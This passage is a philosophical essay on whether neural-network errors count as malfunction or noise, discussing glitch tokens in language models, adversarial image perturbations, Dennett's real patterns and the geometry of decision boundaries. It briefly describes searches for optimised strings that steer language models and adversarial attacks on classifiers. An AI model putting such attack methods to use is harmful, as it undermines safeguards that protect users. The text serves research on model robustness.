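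On this standard, whether a part has malfunctioned depends largely on how one describes its effects. Floridi and colleagues note that Neander takes "what it was selected for" at the lowest level of description that applies. On her reading, the detector a frog uses to catch flies has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, so it works properly even when the frog snaps at a pellet. Similarly, if part of GoogLeNet came to respond to some regularity in the pixels because doing so helped in training, it works properly when it responds to the same regularity in an altered image of a panda. Whether networks learn such regularities is an empirical question.

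This standard comes close to judging the adding program as an adder, and judged that way, the program never errs. Some things would still fail the standard, such as a weight changed by a faulty disk and, arguably, a part that training never shaped.

### Glitch tokens

Language models have such parts, and Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found them by accident. A language model represents each entry in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and entries with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins were sorting the embeddings of some older models into clusters and looking up the entry nearest the middle of each, which should have been typical of its cluster. Instead, the same few odd strings kept turning up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

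When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A GPT-3 model met similar requests with evasions, insults and remarks such as "You are a banana." They then tested all 50,257 entries in the vocabulary and found 374 that the models had trouble repeating. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused". Many were fragments of words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". A sensible reader might also correct what looks like a typing error, so these cases don't require a defect, but it is harder to find a sensible reason for answering "distribute".

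In a technical follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins report evidence against the obvious guess that the strings were simply unfamiliar. They showed three models a few examples of copying and then gave them something new to copy.

| Model | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied | Glitch tokens copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-small | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 | 18 of 85 |
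| GPT2-xl | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 43 of 85 |
| GPT-J | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 17 of 85 |

GPT-J had no trouble copying nonsense strings, which a tokenizer normally splits into short, familiar tokens. It usually failed to copy glitch tokens, which are strings the tokenizer keeps whole.

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that these entries had played hardly any part in training. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately, with a program that merges frequent sequences of characters into single entries. If a string is frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text, it gets an entry, but the model learns almost nothing about it. Readers of the original post found several of the strings on a list of the most active members of a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. Developers would have good reason to leave such comments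 out of the training data.

Land and Bartolo (2024) tested this explanation in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Training leaves the embedding of an unused entry near its starting value, which is usually small, or lets it shrink towards zero. In most of the models, they therefore looked for unusually small embeddings. In models that use the same table for reading and writing, they instead looked for embeddings that resembled those of entries known to be unused. They took the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary and tried to make the model repeat each entry, using prompts that work well for normal ones. They counted an entry as confirmed if its probability of coming next never reached 1 percent.

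For one model, OLMo, these measurements could be compared with the training data, and they closely tracked how often each entry occurred there. A test of 49,575 entries in OLMo's vocabulary found 191 that met the criterion, and 175 of those were in the suspicious 2 percent, so the search missed few. Across models, confirmed entries typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

Some of the models share a vocabulary, which helps to isolate the cause. GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the same dataset they used for training, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 bad entries. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary but trained on other data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed more than 170. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed case only in GPT-J. The problem therefore comes from a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training data, not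 from the string alone.

This is good evidence of a defective part. An embedding's job is to indicate to the rest of the network which piece of text has come in. Tens of thousands of embeddings in the same table do this, but a few cannot. Floridi and colleagues deny that one copy of a program can be worse than another, but the entries in a vocabulary are not copies of each other. They are more like light bulbs from one factory, where the process that fits the filaments missed some of the bulbs.

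Someone could object that training selected nothing for these entries, so they have no function to fail at. Millikan's discussion of categories suggests an answer, which is that a heart that never beat is still a heart, and a defective one, because of the kind of thing it is. Those who don't accept this for embeddings can say that the part is missing instead of broken, which still places the problem in these entries.

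Recent work on repairs supports the same conclusion. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which cites reports of glitch tokens in models as new as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, describes a repair method that doesn't change the model's weights. For each known glitch token, the method searches for a way to divide the same characters into tokens that work normally, and gives the model those instead. Across ten models, this repaired an average of 85.10 percent of the glitch tokens and damaged none of the normal ones. In most cases, then, the rest of the network could do the task once the same text was divided into different tokens.

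But they define a glitch token much more broadly. An entry counts if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that test, 22,026 entries in Llama-3.1-8B are glitch tokens, or 17.17 percent of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size. Most of the extra tokens are probably not undertrained. A model that receives a word as a single token isn't given its letters, so it may miscount them even if the word is common. This is a weakness of the decision to use tokens, and the 85.10 percent figure mixes such cases with true defects.

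A bad entry can also disturb parts of the model that work properly. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier research that found marked deviations in models' middle layers when they process glitch tokens. Those layers may be processing their inputs exactly as they always do, so their odd activity is no reason to call the whole model defective.

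### Altered images and optimised strings

Nobody has found a comparable bad part that explains why the network mislabels the altered panda picture. The picture passes through the same weights that label ordinary pandas correctly, and training shaped all of them. If Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation is right, the error is the sum of many tiny contributions, so no single weight is responsible. Adding altered images to the training set helps, but it adjusts weights throughout the network, which is closer to a redesign than to a repair.

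Optimised strings mostly exploit something the model learned from its training text. Rumbelow and Watkins developed a search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen word, and some of the prompts they found for the word " girl" reflected unpleasant associations that are common on the internet. But they also came across glitch tokens while developing the search, and Land and Bartolo note that several of the undertrained entries they found in Llama 2 had already turned up in other researchers' work on steering model outputs. A string that contains such an entry may work because of a defect, so one has to check what the string contains.

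The verdicts under the three standards differ as follows.

| Input | What the developers wanted | What the objective rewarded | What training selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered image | failure | no verdict, unless training included such images | no failure |
| Optimised string | failure if it draws out text the model should withhold, otherwise often unclear | usually no verdict | no failure, unless the string contains undertrained entries |
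| Glitch token | failure | hardly any verdict, because the entry was so rare | a defective or missing part |

We can reasonably call the panda error a malfunction if we mean that the network didn't do what its developers intended. That may be the sense that matters to someone deciding whether to buy the system or who should pay for the damage. But calling it a malfunction doesn't identify anything to replace or help predict the network's next answer.

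Malfunction also can't excuse GoogLeNet's error on the altered panda. If a chess computer with a burnt-out chip makes absurd moves, its opponent needn't conclude that it was never trying to win, because that description applied only to the machine in working order. Glitch tokens allow a similar excuse. When a model answers "distribute" to " SolidGoldMagikarp", this is weak evidence about what it believes when its input arrives intact. But GoogLeNet was in working order when it called the panda a gibbon, so anyone who says that it recognises pandas has to reconcile that description with the error or give the description up.

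## How much noise can a real pattern carry?

We can still say that GoogLeNet recognises pandas if we count its "gibbon" answer as noise. For Dennett, a pattern is real only if describing the data with it takes fewer bits than listing the data in full, even after the exceptions are included. This limits how many exceptions a real pattern can have, and we can calculate the limit at least for the simple printed pictures in *Real Patterns*.

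### The bar-code frames

Dennett printed six pictures, which he calls frames, labelled A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, his program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, to make five black squares with white gaps between them. He calls this pattern "bar code". The program also printed some dots in the wrong colour: 1 percent in frame D, 10 percent in B, 25 percent in A and C, 33 percent in E and 50 percent in F. The squares are obvious in D, but nobody can see them in F.

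The simplest way to send someone a frame is to give the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this the bit map. For frame D, stating the pattern and then listing the exceptions ("dots 57, 88, …") is shorter.

Naming a dot by its number takes about 10 bits, so the nine or so wrong dots in D would cost about 90 bits. The ninety or so in B would cost about 900, and the saving would already be gone. But Dennett's test doesn't require anyone to have found the shorter description, so the calculation should use the most efficient code there is. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the most efficient list of exceptions takes on average about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

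*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H*, the binary entropy, is the average number of bits needed to record whether a given dot is wrong. It is small when errors are rare, since the answer is nearly always "no", and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is one half. Stating the pattern itself might take roughly another 40 bits.

| Frame | Wrong dots | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the pattern | Saving on 900 bits |
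| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 1% | 73 | 113 | 787 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 462 | 438 |
| A, C | 25% | 730 | 770 | 130 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 863 | 37 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 940 | none (40 bits longer) |

The saving disappears at just under 38 percent. Dennett gives no figures, but he says that a description of frame F as bar code would on average be trivially longer than the bit map. He therefore resists saying that F contains the pattern invisibly, even though the same program produced all six frames.

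Frame E only just passes, and it would fail if stating the pattern took 80 bits instead of 40. But Dennett treats each frame as a window on a much larger body of data. With 9,000 dots of the same kind, the break-even point would rise to about 46 percent, because the pattern has to be stated only once. Exceptions lengthen a description most when their positions are unpredictable. A frame with 99 percent of its dots wrong would therefore take almost as few bits to describe as D, since it would be a nearly perfect bar code with black and white exchanged.

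Ordinary file compression gives a similar result. In a test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, which Geometry Matters reproduces, six checkerboard images with increasing noise each took up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. After compression, they took up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

The limit near 50 percent exists because a dot has only two possible colours. A classifier that chooses among 1,000 labels can be wrong much more often and still follow a real pattern. Writing down one of its answers from scratch takes about 10 bits. Suppose the recipient can see what each picture shows and knows that the classifier usually names it. Marking the errors and giving the wrong labels then takes about 1.5 bits per picture on average if the classifier is wrong about a tenth of them, and about 6 bits if it is wrong about half, which is still a good saving. So even a classifier that often mislabels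 ordinary photographs can pass Dennett's test easily.

### Three attitudes to the exceptions

People seldom need an exact copy of a frame. Dennett distinguishes three attitudes they can take to the noise in frame A. Someone who wants every detail lists the exceptions, starting with dots 7, 8 and 11. Someone who cares that there is noise, but not where it falls, can say "bar code with 25% noise", which makes frames A and C count as the same pattern. Someone who doesn't care about the noise can say "bar code".

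Dennett illustrates the middle attitude with a sentence in his own article that he filled with misspellings to make a point about copy-editing. A copy editor would normally correct them. Dennett wanted the printer to keep them, although any other misspellings would have worked as well.

Stating the noise rate adds only a few bits to a description. The Bactra Review's review of Dennett's *Brainchildren* points out that randomness is easy to compress if the aim is only to reproduce the statistics, as in "to model coin tossing, toss a coin". Someone who knows that a frame is bar code with 25 percent noise can print the squares and then flip a random quarter of the dots. The copy will look much like frame A, but it will match A at only about 62 percent of the dots, while a clean bar code would match at 75 percent. Which copy is better depends on whether the aim is to reproduce the frame's overall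 look or its individual dots.

Comparing either short description with the 900-bit map would be unfair, because neither reproduces the frame. A description's shortness also proves little if it doesn't have to list the exceptions. "All black with 47 percent noise" is short too, and it is about as true of frame A as "bar code with 25 percent noise" is. Dennett's test for such descriptions is whether someone could make money by betting on them.

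### Jones and Brown place their bets

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who look at the same data and bet on what comes next. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as bar code at the noise level of frame E, and looks for odds that allow for the errors he expects. Brown uses a much more complicated pattern that predicts many of the exceptions Jones tolerates, so he budgets for only about 5 percent errors. Brown says that what Jones calls noise is really pattern, and that his own pattern is therefore more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with a sloppier system, because he does less work per bet and can make more bets.

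At even odds, a hundred one-dollar bets would earn Jones about 34 dollars and Brown 90, so Jones could match Brown's winnings by placing nearly three times as many bets. His budget also depends on no opponent choosing which cases he bets on. If they had to send exact copies of a 900-dot frame, listing the remaining exceptions would take about 258 bits for Brown and 823 for Jones. Brown's method would then be shorter if he could state his pattern in fewer than about 605 bits.

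Dennett thinks the choice between a compact pattern with a lot of noise and a longer one with less depends on how quickly and reliably we can spot the compact one, how dangerous errors are, and how much effort we can spare for detection and calculation. Evolution and culture have usually made this choice for us. He borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are. Scientists also accept some error in exchange for simplicity when they use Newton's mechanics for everyday engineering. They sometimes accept a high error rate, as when they treat an inherited trait as caused by a single gene.

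An error rate that is fine in a program for sorting holiday photographs may be unacceptable in one that advises people about drugs. The harm an error can cause affects whether anyone should rely on the pattern, but not how much the pattern shortens a description of the program's answers. A dangerous error is therefore not automatically evidence that the pattern isn't there.

### Noise with no clean pattern underneath

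Jones's noise is whatever his pattern leaves out, and it had enough structure for Brown to exploit. People can easily overlook such structure. Dennett notes that if someone rewrote frame B as hexadecimal digits, which pack four dots into each symbol, most people couldn't tell the result from a random series. The bar code would still be there, but the wrong dots would no longer stand out. He adds that creatures with other senses or interests might readily perceive patterns that we miss.

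The word "noise" also suggests interference with something that was clean to begin with. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, distinguishes this kind of noise from a second kind that is there from the start, like the hiss in a sound recording. Dennett's example involves the first kind, since his program added noise to a perfect bar code. But Brons argues that the analogy with beliefs needs the second kind, because it would make little sense to ask whether a pattern is really there if someone had put it there and then disturbed it.

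On Fodor's view, which requires matching structures in the brain, beliefs would be like the spoiled bar code, because errors of performance and observation would partly hide an orderly inner process. Dennett made more frames to show that a similar appearance can arise without such a process. Their black dots were densest around five positions along the row and thinned out gradually on either side. A second program then repeatedly picked three vertically adjacent dots at random and gave them all the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp edges, although neither step printed a square. Someone looking closely can tell these frames from the originals, because some edges are a dot or so out of place. Dennett thinks it can still be rational to ignore the difference and call them all bar code.

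GoogLeNet is more like this second set of frames. The same weights produce its right and wrong answers, so when it classified the panda as a gibbon, there may have been no inner process of correct recognition for the altered pixels to disturb.

### When observers disagree about what is noise

Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella. They describe her beliefs and wishes in broadly similar ways but differ on some details, so they sometimes make different predictions. In the most serious case, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

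When both are right, or both are wrong, the result favours neither. When they disagree, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does, and there may be no regularity in these wins that either could use to improve his account. If Ella kills herself, Jones can put his mistake down to noise. Dennett thinks this is no more of an excuse than Brown made when he wrongly predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster. There would surely be evidence in Brown's favour in her last few seconds, and someone who examined her closely enough might have found it earlier, but only by leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

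The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperature different numbers. Dennett finds this too mild, because changing temperature scales doesn't change anyone's predictions. He holds that two conflicting patterns can be equally real, that their users may disagree about what is noise, and that there need be no deeper fact to settle the matter. In a footnote he describes two people who make identical predictions about a machine but think it is running different programs, so they disagree about which of its actions are errors. He says there is no answer to which program it is really running.

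Some interpretations are still wrong. Dennett says one can refute an interpretation by forcing its defender to tell absurd stories, such as that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. Both accounts of Ella must also predict reliably over the long run, and neither observer can have a way to foresee the other's failures. Jones and Brown meet this last condition with Ella, but two observers of a network may not. One might say that GoogLeNet recognises pandas and treat "gibbon" as noise, while the other can work out from the weights when such answers will occur.

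Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that a notion this indeterminate cannot support realism about beliefs. Dennett says that beliefs, like centres of gravity, are useful abstractions. Engel asks whether such abstractions are useful because they yield good predictions or because they fit a reality that doesn't depend on observers. Only the second would be realism in the usual sense, and Engel complains that Dennett never explains how patterns of belief relate to physical patterns. Ella's case strengthens the objection, because only the observers' records of prediction count for or against either account there.

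### Is every pattern real?

If two conflicting patterns can be real, it is hard to see what would limit the number of real patterns. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that nothing does. He treats a data set *E* as the sum of a pattern *A* and a remainder *R*. For any other pattern *B* of the same length, a different remainder makes the sum equal *E*. Every possible pattern is therefore present in every data set, at some level of noise.

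McAllister's main example is the height of the sea around the world. The earth's rotation produces one pattern, a bulge that makes the sea about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. This pattern is simple, but actual heights differ from it a good deal. Uneven masses inside the earth add a second pattern, which puts the sea around Iceland about 150 metres above the sea around Sri Lanka. On a smaller scale, the Pacific end of the Panama Canal is about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end. Oceanographers take all of these patterns seriously, although each counts as noise to someone studying another.

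He concludes that no level of noise can separate real patterns from unreal ones, since any cut-off, such as 10 percent, would be a human convention. He also rejects the saving in bits as a test. Suppose a cause produces a pattern that shortens the description of one experiment's results. A second experiment could combine the same cause with different disturbances, chosen so that an unrelated pattern shortens the description more, but the cause would be just as real. In his view every pattern is evidence of something in the world, even if nobody has looked for it yet. For example, astronomers who studied starlight ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their data until R. Elizabeth Griffin used them to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

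McAllister went further in an earlier paper, *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, and claimed that empirical data cannot be compressed at all. If so, they would contain no real patterns in Dennett's sense. This is hard to accept, because ordinary software compresses photographs and sound recordings without losing any information. In 2026 McAllister himself allows that a pattern typically shortens the description of the data when it accounts for much of their variation.

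The bar-code frames suggest a reply to the rest of McAllister's argument. A checkerboard of single black and white dots is "present" in frame A in McAllister's sense, but it agrees with the frame at only about half the dots, so using it to describe the frame saves no bits and betting on it wins no money. Dennett's limit on noise is also less arbitrary than a 10 percent rule, because it comes from comparing the description with the bit map. The second experiment is harder to answer, since it does show that the saving depends on what else is in the data. But Dennett already accepts this when he denies that frame F contains the bar code, although the bar-code program made it. He is asking which descriptions are worth using, while McAllister is asking which causes left a trace.

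James Ladyman and Don Ross, who are realists about scientific patterns in general, wanted a stricter test than Dennett's. Under their 2007 definition, which McAllister quotes, a real pattern must support predictions about new cases, and it must carry information that one couldn't predict from another real pattern of lower "logical depth". Logical depth is roughly the amount of computation needed to rebuild the data from a compressed description. McAllister objects that this definition allows at most one real pattern in any data set, for no reason except convenience. His reading may be too strict, because Brown's complicated pattern predicts exceptions that Jones's simpler one misses, so the definition seems to allow both.

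In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman adds that science rarely relies on a single set of data. Others had proposed tectonic plates on the evidence of rocks and fossils, and geologists finally accepted them when magnetic measurements from the ocean floor supported the same conclusion. An arbitrary pattern in sea heights has no such support from other data. Brading (2010) answers McAllister more gently in *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, urging realists not to rule out from the start that the world contains several overlapping kinds of thing.

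Ladyman's requirement is harder for GoogLeNet to meet than for a chat model, which can give several kinds of answer about what a picture shows. The only evidence on whether GoogLeNet recognises pandas is its labels and scores, including those it gives the altered panda.

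## Can an input chosen to cause an error count as noise?

GoogLeNet mislabels some ordinary photographs, and nobody takes those errors to show that it can't recognise animals. If the altered panda is the same sort of error, we can treat it as another exception. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make the best case for this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that if a network mislabels even a small share of randomly disturbed versions of a picture, it will usually also mislabel a version very close to the original, so it isn't surprising when a search finds one.

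### How far away is the nearest error?

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, which makes it a point in a space with that many dimensions. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers, as in ordinary geometry. If each number runs from 0 to 1, an altered panda picture of this size is about 2.7 away from the original.

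Suppose someone adds random noise to a picture that a classifier labels correctly. Each pixel value shifts by an amount drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. Suppose also that the classifier mislabels 1 percent of the noisy copies.

Ford and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which the decision boundary is flat. This is the surface that separates the pictures with the right label from those with a wrong one. All that matters about a noisy copy is then how far the noise has pushed it straight towards the boundary. The push in any one direction follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If the boundary is at distance *d*, a copy gets a wrong label when the push exceeds *d*. The error rate μ is therefore

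μ = Φ(−*d*/σ), which gives *d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *t*. For an error rate of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23.

The noisy copies are much farther away. Each of the *n* numbers adds σ² on average to the squared length of the noise, so the typical length is σ√*n*. For this picture that is 0.1 × 388, or 38.8, about 167 times the distance to the nearest error. With only three numbers instead of 150,528, the typical length would be about 0.17, less than the distance to that error.

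This is because random changes mostly cancel and chosen ones add up, the same reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave for a single unit. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that the random changes a linear classifier can withstand are larger than the chosen ones by a factor of √*n*.

A more accurate classifier gains little protection. If it mislabelled only one noisy copy in a million, the nearest error would be 0.48 away, and at one in a billion, 0.60 away. Both distances are much smaller than the change to the panda. On this argument, anyone who accepts "it names the animal, with a few exceptions under noise" should already expect an exception very close to the picture.

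### Do real networks fit the calculation?

The calculation assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent at each number, that a noisy copy has the same correct label as the original, and that the boundary is flat. The result depends mostly on the flat boundary. A classifier that errs only on pictures more than about 39 away from the original, in any direction, would also mislabel about 1 percent of the noisy copies, but its nearest error would be about 39 away instead of 0.23.

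Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. It applies to the noisy copies, not the original picture. At least half of the copies must lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, and no boundary does better than a flat one. Even for the imaginary classifier, about half of the noisy copies are within 0.17 of an error.

To compare real networks with the flat case, they took test pictures and found the noise level at which each network mislabelled 1 percent of the noisy copies. They then searched step by step for the nearest error. The networks were trained on two standard collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures, and ImageNet, which has full photographs. Most test pictures lay close to the predicted line. The search can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the ones they measured.

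One of their examples is a panda. At a noise level of 0.08, the network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The formula would give that distance only if the network had mislabelled about 38 percent of the noisy copies.

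A network for handwritten digits was an exception in the other direction. Its developers had trained it on altered digits, and it withstood small chosen changes well, but it got only 78.2 percent of heavily noisy digits right, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that the flatness assumption doesn't hold for this network. The link between random and chosen errors is therefore common among networks but not universal.

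Later measurements partly support this account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the closest error to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the closest error in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to fifty directions. The distances grew slowly and smoothly, so the errors near an image form large continuous regions rather than the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

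However, the boundaries in ordinarily trained networks tended to curve away from the picture, and they curved more in the directions of the errors than in random directions. Training on altered pictures made the boundaries flatter, yet the CIFAR-10 network that departed most from the prediction for a flat boundary in the 2019 experiments had also been trained this way. Both results can hold because curvature is a local property of the boundary, while random noise reaches much farther out.

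Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different explanation. They adjusted random static until a network assigned it to one class with more than 90 percent confidence, then measured in how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. The region for "cat" therefore extends in nearly every direction, and every picture of a dog lies close to it. The high figure partly reflects how little adjustment the static needed.

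They agree with the 2019 paper that an error lies near every picture, but disagree about what would remove it. They think a network needs smaller regions, not just a lower error rate under noise. Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller regions, though even the best varied in about 250 directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general mathematical explanation for nearby errors, that even a small set of errors can be close to most points in a high-dimensional space. It leaves open whether real data have enough structure to avoid this.

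### Ordinary mistakes and obvious ones

A nearby error could still differ in kind from the errors that people tolerate. Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested this in *When adversarial examples are excusable* by training a network to tell whether a drawn curve crosses itself, a question whose right answer they could compute. After training on 66 million drawings, the network got 98.75 percent of new ones right.

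The model's ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard drawings. For 53 percent of them, a tiny change to the curve would have changed the correct answer, compared with 6 percent of drawings in general. When Kindermans and Staats searched for small pixel changes that would cause errors, accuracy fell to 12.86 percent, and the new mistakes were as likely on easy drawings as on hard ones. In many of the newly misclassified drawings, the curve plainly crossed itself.

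This is a reason not to put both kinds of mistake on one list. But in the same experiments, the difference depended on training. Adding random noise to the training pictures reduced the attack's success by more than 90 percent, and most of the remaining errors were on cases that are hard for people too. "Noise" is a fairer name for those errors than for the first network's.

The difference is also less sharp for photographs. Ford and colleagues collected ordinary ImageNet test pictures that a network got wrong although no person would. Networks that learn from photographs have far fewer examples than the curve network had, and they make silly mistakes even on pictures that nobody chose to fool them. So an error can be silly without anyone having searched for it, and its silliness is a poor reason for refusing to call it noise.

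### The average case and the worst case

A standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues studied classified 94.78 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. The network got none right when a search could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The first figure is an average over pictures that nobody chose for their difficulty, while the second is the accuracy on the worst altered version of each picture within that limit.

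Noise in Dennett's bar-code frames is measured as an average, the share of dots that have the wrong colour. In high dimensions, the average can be excellent even when the worst case is terrible. By the flat-boundary calculation, small random noise ten times as long as the distance to the nearest error would have to move almost 39 standard deviations towards the boundary to reach it, which will never happen in practice. An observer who tested the classifier with such noise would find no errors. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that random sampling can fail to reveal that nearly every picture is open to a tiny attack.

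Tolerating a few failures also makes a classifier much easier to build. In a simplified problem in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a classifier that must withstand every small change loses a fixed amount of accuracy. If a small share of the possible changes may cause errors, the lost accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Having many dimensions does no harm to an observer who only needs the classifier to be right nearly always, but it gives an attacker more possible changes to choose from.

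### A bettor with an opponent

In Dennett's example, Jones bets on a simple pattern and budgets for its errors. When a prediction fails, he can "take [his] budgeted loss and move on" because he expects failures to continue at about the same rate. If an opponent chooses the cases, Jones can no longer expect a steady rate of failure.

Suppose an observer predicts that a classifier will correctly name the animal in each picture, and bets on each prediction. The prediction is right for 99 percent of ordinary inputs and 10 percent of adversarial ones. If a share *a* of the inputs is adversarial, the prediction is right with probability 0.99 − 0.89*a*. At even stakes, the observer breaks even when *a* is about 55 percent. If a wrong prediction loses 20 times as much as a right one wins, the observer has to be right 20 times out of 21 to break even, so the bets lose money once *a* exceeds about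 4 percent.

| Adversarial share of inputs | Predictions that are right | Profit on 100 bets if a miss costs 1 | Profit on 100 bets if a miss costs 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99% | 98 | 79 |
| 1% | 98.1% | 96 | 60 |
| 5% | 94.6% | 89 | −14 |
| 10% | 90.1% | 80 | −108 |
| 55% | 50.1% | 0 | −949 |
| 100% | 10% | −80 | −1,790 |

The assumed accuracies are realistic. Kindermans and Staats measured accuracies of 98.75 and 12.86 percent, which give limits of about 57 and 4 percent.

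If the share of adversarial inputs stayed at 10 percent, the observer could ask for better odds and keep making money. But once they have agreed on the odds, the opponent can raise the share to 100 percent. The observer's past record gives no protection, because it consists of cases the opponent didn't pick.

### Did the pattern change, or only the bets?

Someone could reply that the opponent has ruined the bettor without changing the pattern. Frame B is the bar code with 10 percent of its dots wrong. An opponent who offers bets only on the ninety or so wrong dots will bankrupt Jones, but the dots in the frame stay the same, so the bar code is as real as it was before.

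This reply is right about the frame, and it shows that losing money under such conditions doesn't prove that a pattern is absent. Even stakes are also a harsh test for a classifier with 1,000 labels, since a random guess is right only 0.1 percent of the time. At an adversarial share of 55 percent, where the even-money bettor stops winning, "it names the animal" still shortens the description of the classifier's answers considerably. Even if every input is adversarial and the prediction is right only 10 percent of the time, the description takes about 9.4 bits per answer instead of 10.

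Dennett requires only that the bettor do better than chance. He contrasts this with astrology, where people have got rich by selling the patterns but never by betting on them. Jones got rich by betting until someone started choosing the cases he bet on.

A bettor who misses because an opponent chose his bets isn't unlucky, since bad luck evens out. Someone with an error rate of 1 percent who makes 10,000 bets can expect about 100 misses, give or take 10 or so. If an opponent keeps choosing the bets, making more of them won't bring the misses back to that rate.

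The reply also depends on the dots being fixed before the betting starts. A classifier has no fixed set of answers until someone decides which inputs to include. If the set covers the inputs people have given it, the attacker adds to the set, and each addition makes the description longer. If every input were adversarial and every attack succeeded, the description would be no shorter than a list of the answers. If the set covers every possible picture, the attacker adds nothing, but almost all possible pictures are static and show no animal to name.

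The reply works best if the set contains only pictures that nobody chose in order to cause an error. The classifier then names animals with 1 percent noise, whatever an attacker does. But this set leaves out the altered panda, which therefore isn't part of the noise, because noise consists of the failures among the cases a pattern covers. Defending the pattern this way puts a limit on the description instead of treating the adversarial error as noise.

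### How often, how costly and how predictable?

Whether the observer should worry about adversarial inputs depends on how often they turn up, which depends on the people who use the classifier. The same classifier might never receive one when sorting a family's photographs, but receive them every day when filtering banned images.

Error rates can also jump when nobody is attacking. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy pictures. It classified 57 percent of very noisy pictures correctly, but 10 percent after ordinary JPEG compression, which changed the pictures in ways that people could hardly see. In one example, its answer went from "space shuttle" with 99 percent confidence to "submarine". An error budget that holds for one source of pictures may therefore fail for another, even if nobody chose either source to cause errors.

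The size of the loss from each error is a separate matter, and it changes only how many adversarial inputs the observer can tolerate. If a miss lost the observer 99 times as much as a win gained, the ordinary errors alone would cancel out the gains, and the observer could tolerate no adversarial inputs. In practice, adversarial inputs tend to be more frequent where a wrong answer does more harm, because an attacker has more to gain there. The wrong dots in Dennett's frames are placed without regard to the harm an error would do.

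If the observer could predict which inputs were adversarial, they could stop the losses by declining those bets, or win 90 percent of the time by betting that the classifier will be wrong. Testing the classifier's answers might help the observer identify these inputs, though looking at the pictures doesn't. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes earlier work that detects adversarial pictures by their closeness to the decision boundary, where many of their neighbours get a different label.

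An attacker can probably defeat a simple version of this test. In one example from Ford and colleagues, a search found an error 0.12 away from the original picture, and the network gave the wrong label a probability of 61.4 percent. Moving the picture another 0.07 in the same direction raised this to 99 percent. The picture was then well away from the boundary, and the total change was still tiny.

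An observer with the network's weights could simply calculate the answer. One without them might still learn something from other networks.

### Errors that several models share

Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with digits and Zhang and colleagues' attacks on commercial models suggest that a change made to fool one network fools others more often than a random change of the same size. This would not happen if the errors of different networks were unrelated.

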